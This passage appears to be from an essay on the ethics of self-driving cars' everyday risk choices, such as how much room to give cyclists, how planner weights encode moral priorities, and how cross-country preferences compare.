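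The experiment is less informative about cyclists. Participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person in it, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.088). The main reason to give cyclists extra room on a real road is that they are easier to hurt. That reason didn't apply in the experiment, because every collision was fatal for everyone involved.

### Common choices with tiny effects

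The argument from rarity does not apply to ordinary driving, because a car chooses its speed and position throughout every journey. Braking hard does not settle these choices either, because the car makes them before anything has gone wrong.

Small risks make these choices hard to test. A company would need about 3.5 billion passes at each of the two lane positions to distinguish a fall from 5 to 4 injured cyclists per 100 million passes from chance at the usual 95 per cent level. By mid-2026, Waymo's fleet had been in only nine injury crashes with cyclists. Companies will therefore have to use near misses and simulations to choose most lane positions, and nobody will be able to check the predicted injuries against real ones for a long time.

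### Weights that nobody labelled as moral

In some ways, preferences about ordinary risk are easier to encode than preferences about whom to spare in a crash. Some motion planners, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, already compare paths by estimated risk. The car needs to recognise a cyclist but not guess anyone's age. It usually has seconds to respond, and a mistake of a few centimetres rarely hurts anybody.

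A weight can affect who gets hurt even if no one chose it for that reason. An engineer who raises the penalty for leaving the middle of the lane, to make the ride smoother, also moves the car closer to cyclists. Google and Waymo have patented a form of risk management for cars, but Krügel and Uhl note that the patents don't specify how the severity of each harm is set or who sets it.

Training a network on human driving can hide the weights further. Himmelreich cites research showing that drivers tend to discriminate by age, race and income when they yield, and a network that copies them could learn to do the same. He also describes a financial incentive for companies to make their cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods, because American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependants lose. These are warnings about what could happen, not findings about any company's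 cars.

Even a formula that is open to inspection can contain values that are easy to miss. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. The scores for staying behind and for overtaking with a small, medium or large gap reflect what three people want: a policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and no car following closely for long.

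With equal weights for all three people, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

Equal weights sound neutral, but the formulas that produce the scores also express priorities. A car one metre over the centre line still gets

$$e^{-0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.82$$

out of 1 from the policymaker at that moment, while a driver who has waited five seconds too long gives it only

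$$e^{-0.2 \times 5} \approx 0.37$$

Five seconds of impatience therefore lowers a score more than three times as much as driving a metre into the wrong lane, which is not apparent from the weights alone.

Suryana and colleagues also added a factor that lowers the total score when the weights are uneven, to discourage designers from ignoring anybody. But for any given set of weights, it multiplies the scores of all four options by the same number, so it cannot change which option scores highest, though it can produce a tie if one person's weight is zero. They acknowledge that their method does not determine what the weights should be.

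*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, used similar scores to decide when a simulated car should search for a new path. The search began whenever anyone's score fell below 0.7, and the planner could then temporarily lower the penalty for entering a prohibited lane. Without this rule, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the rule was used, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds.

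An inspector could see that this car changed its plan and broke a traffic rule because its driver had become impatient. A single total cost would not show the reason so exactly. Suryana and colleagues accept that a threshold cannot capture how people judge whether it is safe to pass when there is oncoming traffic.

Inspectors can also learn a good deal without reading any code. Even if an end-to-end network controls the car, they could send it past a dummy cyclist a thousand times and measure how much room it leaves. That is much easier than finding out whom the same network would hit in a dilemma crash.

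### Disagreement measured in centimetres

The most direct evidence across countries suggests that people disagree less about everyday risk than one might expect. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found them "strikingly similar". In every country, the vast majority departed from the principle of simply minimizing the chance of an accident.

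This is a reason to doubt that the argument from disagreement applies to ordinary driving, but the evidence comes from only eight countries, compared with 130 in the Moral Machine's analysis. Countries can also agree on what to favor and still differ in how strongly they favor it, as they did in the Moral Machine. For most countries, nobody has measured how much extra risk to a passenger people would accept to make a cyclist safer.

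Research on the ethics of these cars also comes disproportionately from a few places. The 18 specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed worked in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. One thought Dutch and American cyclists behave differently at pedestrian crossings because of local custom, not because they disagree about morality. Another said a car should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. Chen and colleagues admit that their review relies mainly on Western philosophy and English-language scholarship, and may neglect traditions that matter in China or Japan.

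Regulators do not all define safety the same way either. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) found that United Nations and European Union rules require the absence of unreasonable risk. In Germany's ordinance on autonomous driving, safety sometimes seems to mean no risk at all and sometimes only no unreasonable risk. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, recommended that cars help redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. This implies that a car should give cyclists more room, but the recommendation does not specify how much.

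Where people do disagree about risk in ordinary driving, they may find it easier to compromise than in a dilemma crash, where any choice harms someone whom one side would have spared. Suppose one country counts a serious injury to a cyclist the same as one to a passenger, and another counts it double. In the invented example, the best position is 36 cm towards the lorry for the first country and 52 cm for the second. Over 4 billion passes a year, driving at 52 cm instead of 36 cm would give the second country about 26 fewer seriously injured cyclists and 37 more seriously injured passengers. A car that drives at 44 cm would give each country part of what it wants.

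Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample of the people it will affect. Averaging those judgements still gives a minority less influence than a majority, but a minority that wants more room for cyclists would get a few extra centimetres. Some everyday choices, such as whether to overtake a cyclist or stay behind, have no middle position, and in Suryana and colleagues' simulation a small change in weights could determine which the car does.

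### Whether this is still the trolley problem

A critic could object that none of this is the trolley problem any more, since a car passing a cyclist faces neither an unavoidable collision nor certain outcomes. Himmelreich quotes Barbara Fried, who says that none of the moral principles from the trolley debate "can handle the problem of garden-variety risk". In an example from Krügel and Uhl, a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, prefers one certain death to two. It is less clear that she must prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two. The first has fewer expected deaths, but a utilitarian does not have to judge risks by expected deaths.

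The critic is right about trolley cases. A story about five workmen on a track doesn't determine how far a car should stay from a cyclist, and calling the choice a statistical trolley doesn't provide the weights needed to make it. Krügel and Uhl called their experiment "a continuous trolley problem" in the title of the 2022 version but dropped the phrase from the published title.

The trolley problem in the philosophers' sense is harder to set aside, because people may judge similar ways of shifting risk differently. One example is the car that moves away from a cyclist at some risk to its own passengers, and another is the car in Google's patent that moves away from a truck and towards a small car. If both moves reduced expected injuries by the same amount, many people would probably still accept the first and hesitate over the second. Explaining why is the kind of task Thomson set. The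 reason may be that the first car puts the added risk on its own passengers, who chose the ride, while the second puts it on a stranger who was in less danger before.

Another explanation depends on who gains over time. The German ethics commission's comparison with vaccination applies to someone who cycles some days and takes a driverless taxi on others, and so gains overall. But it doesn't apply to someone who can only afford a small car, if every self-driving car that passes between her and a truck moves slightly closer to her.
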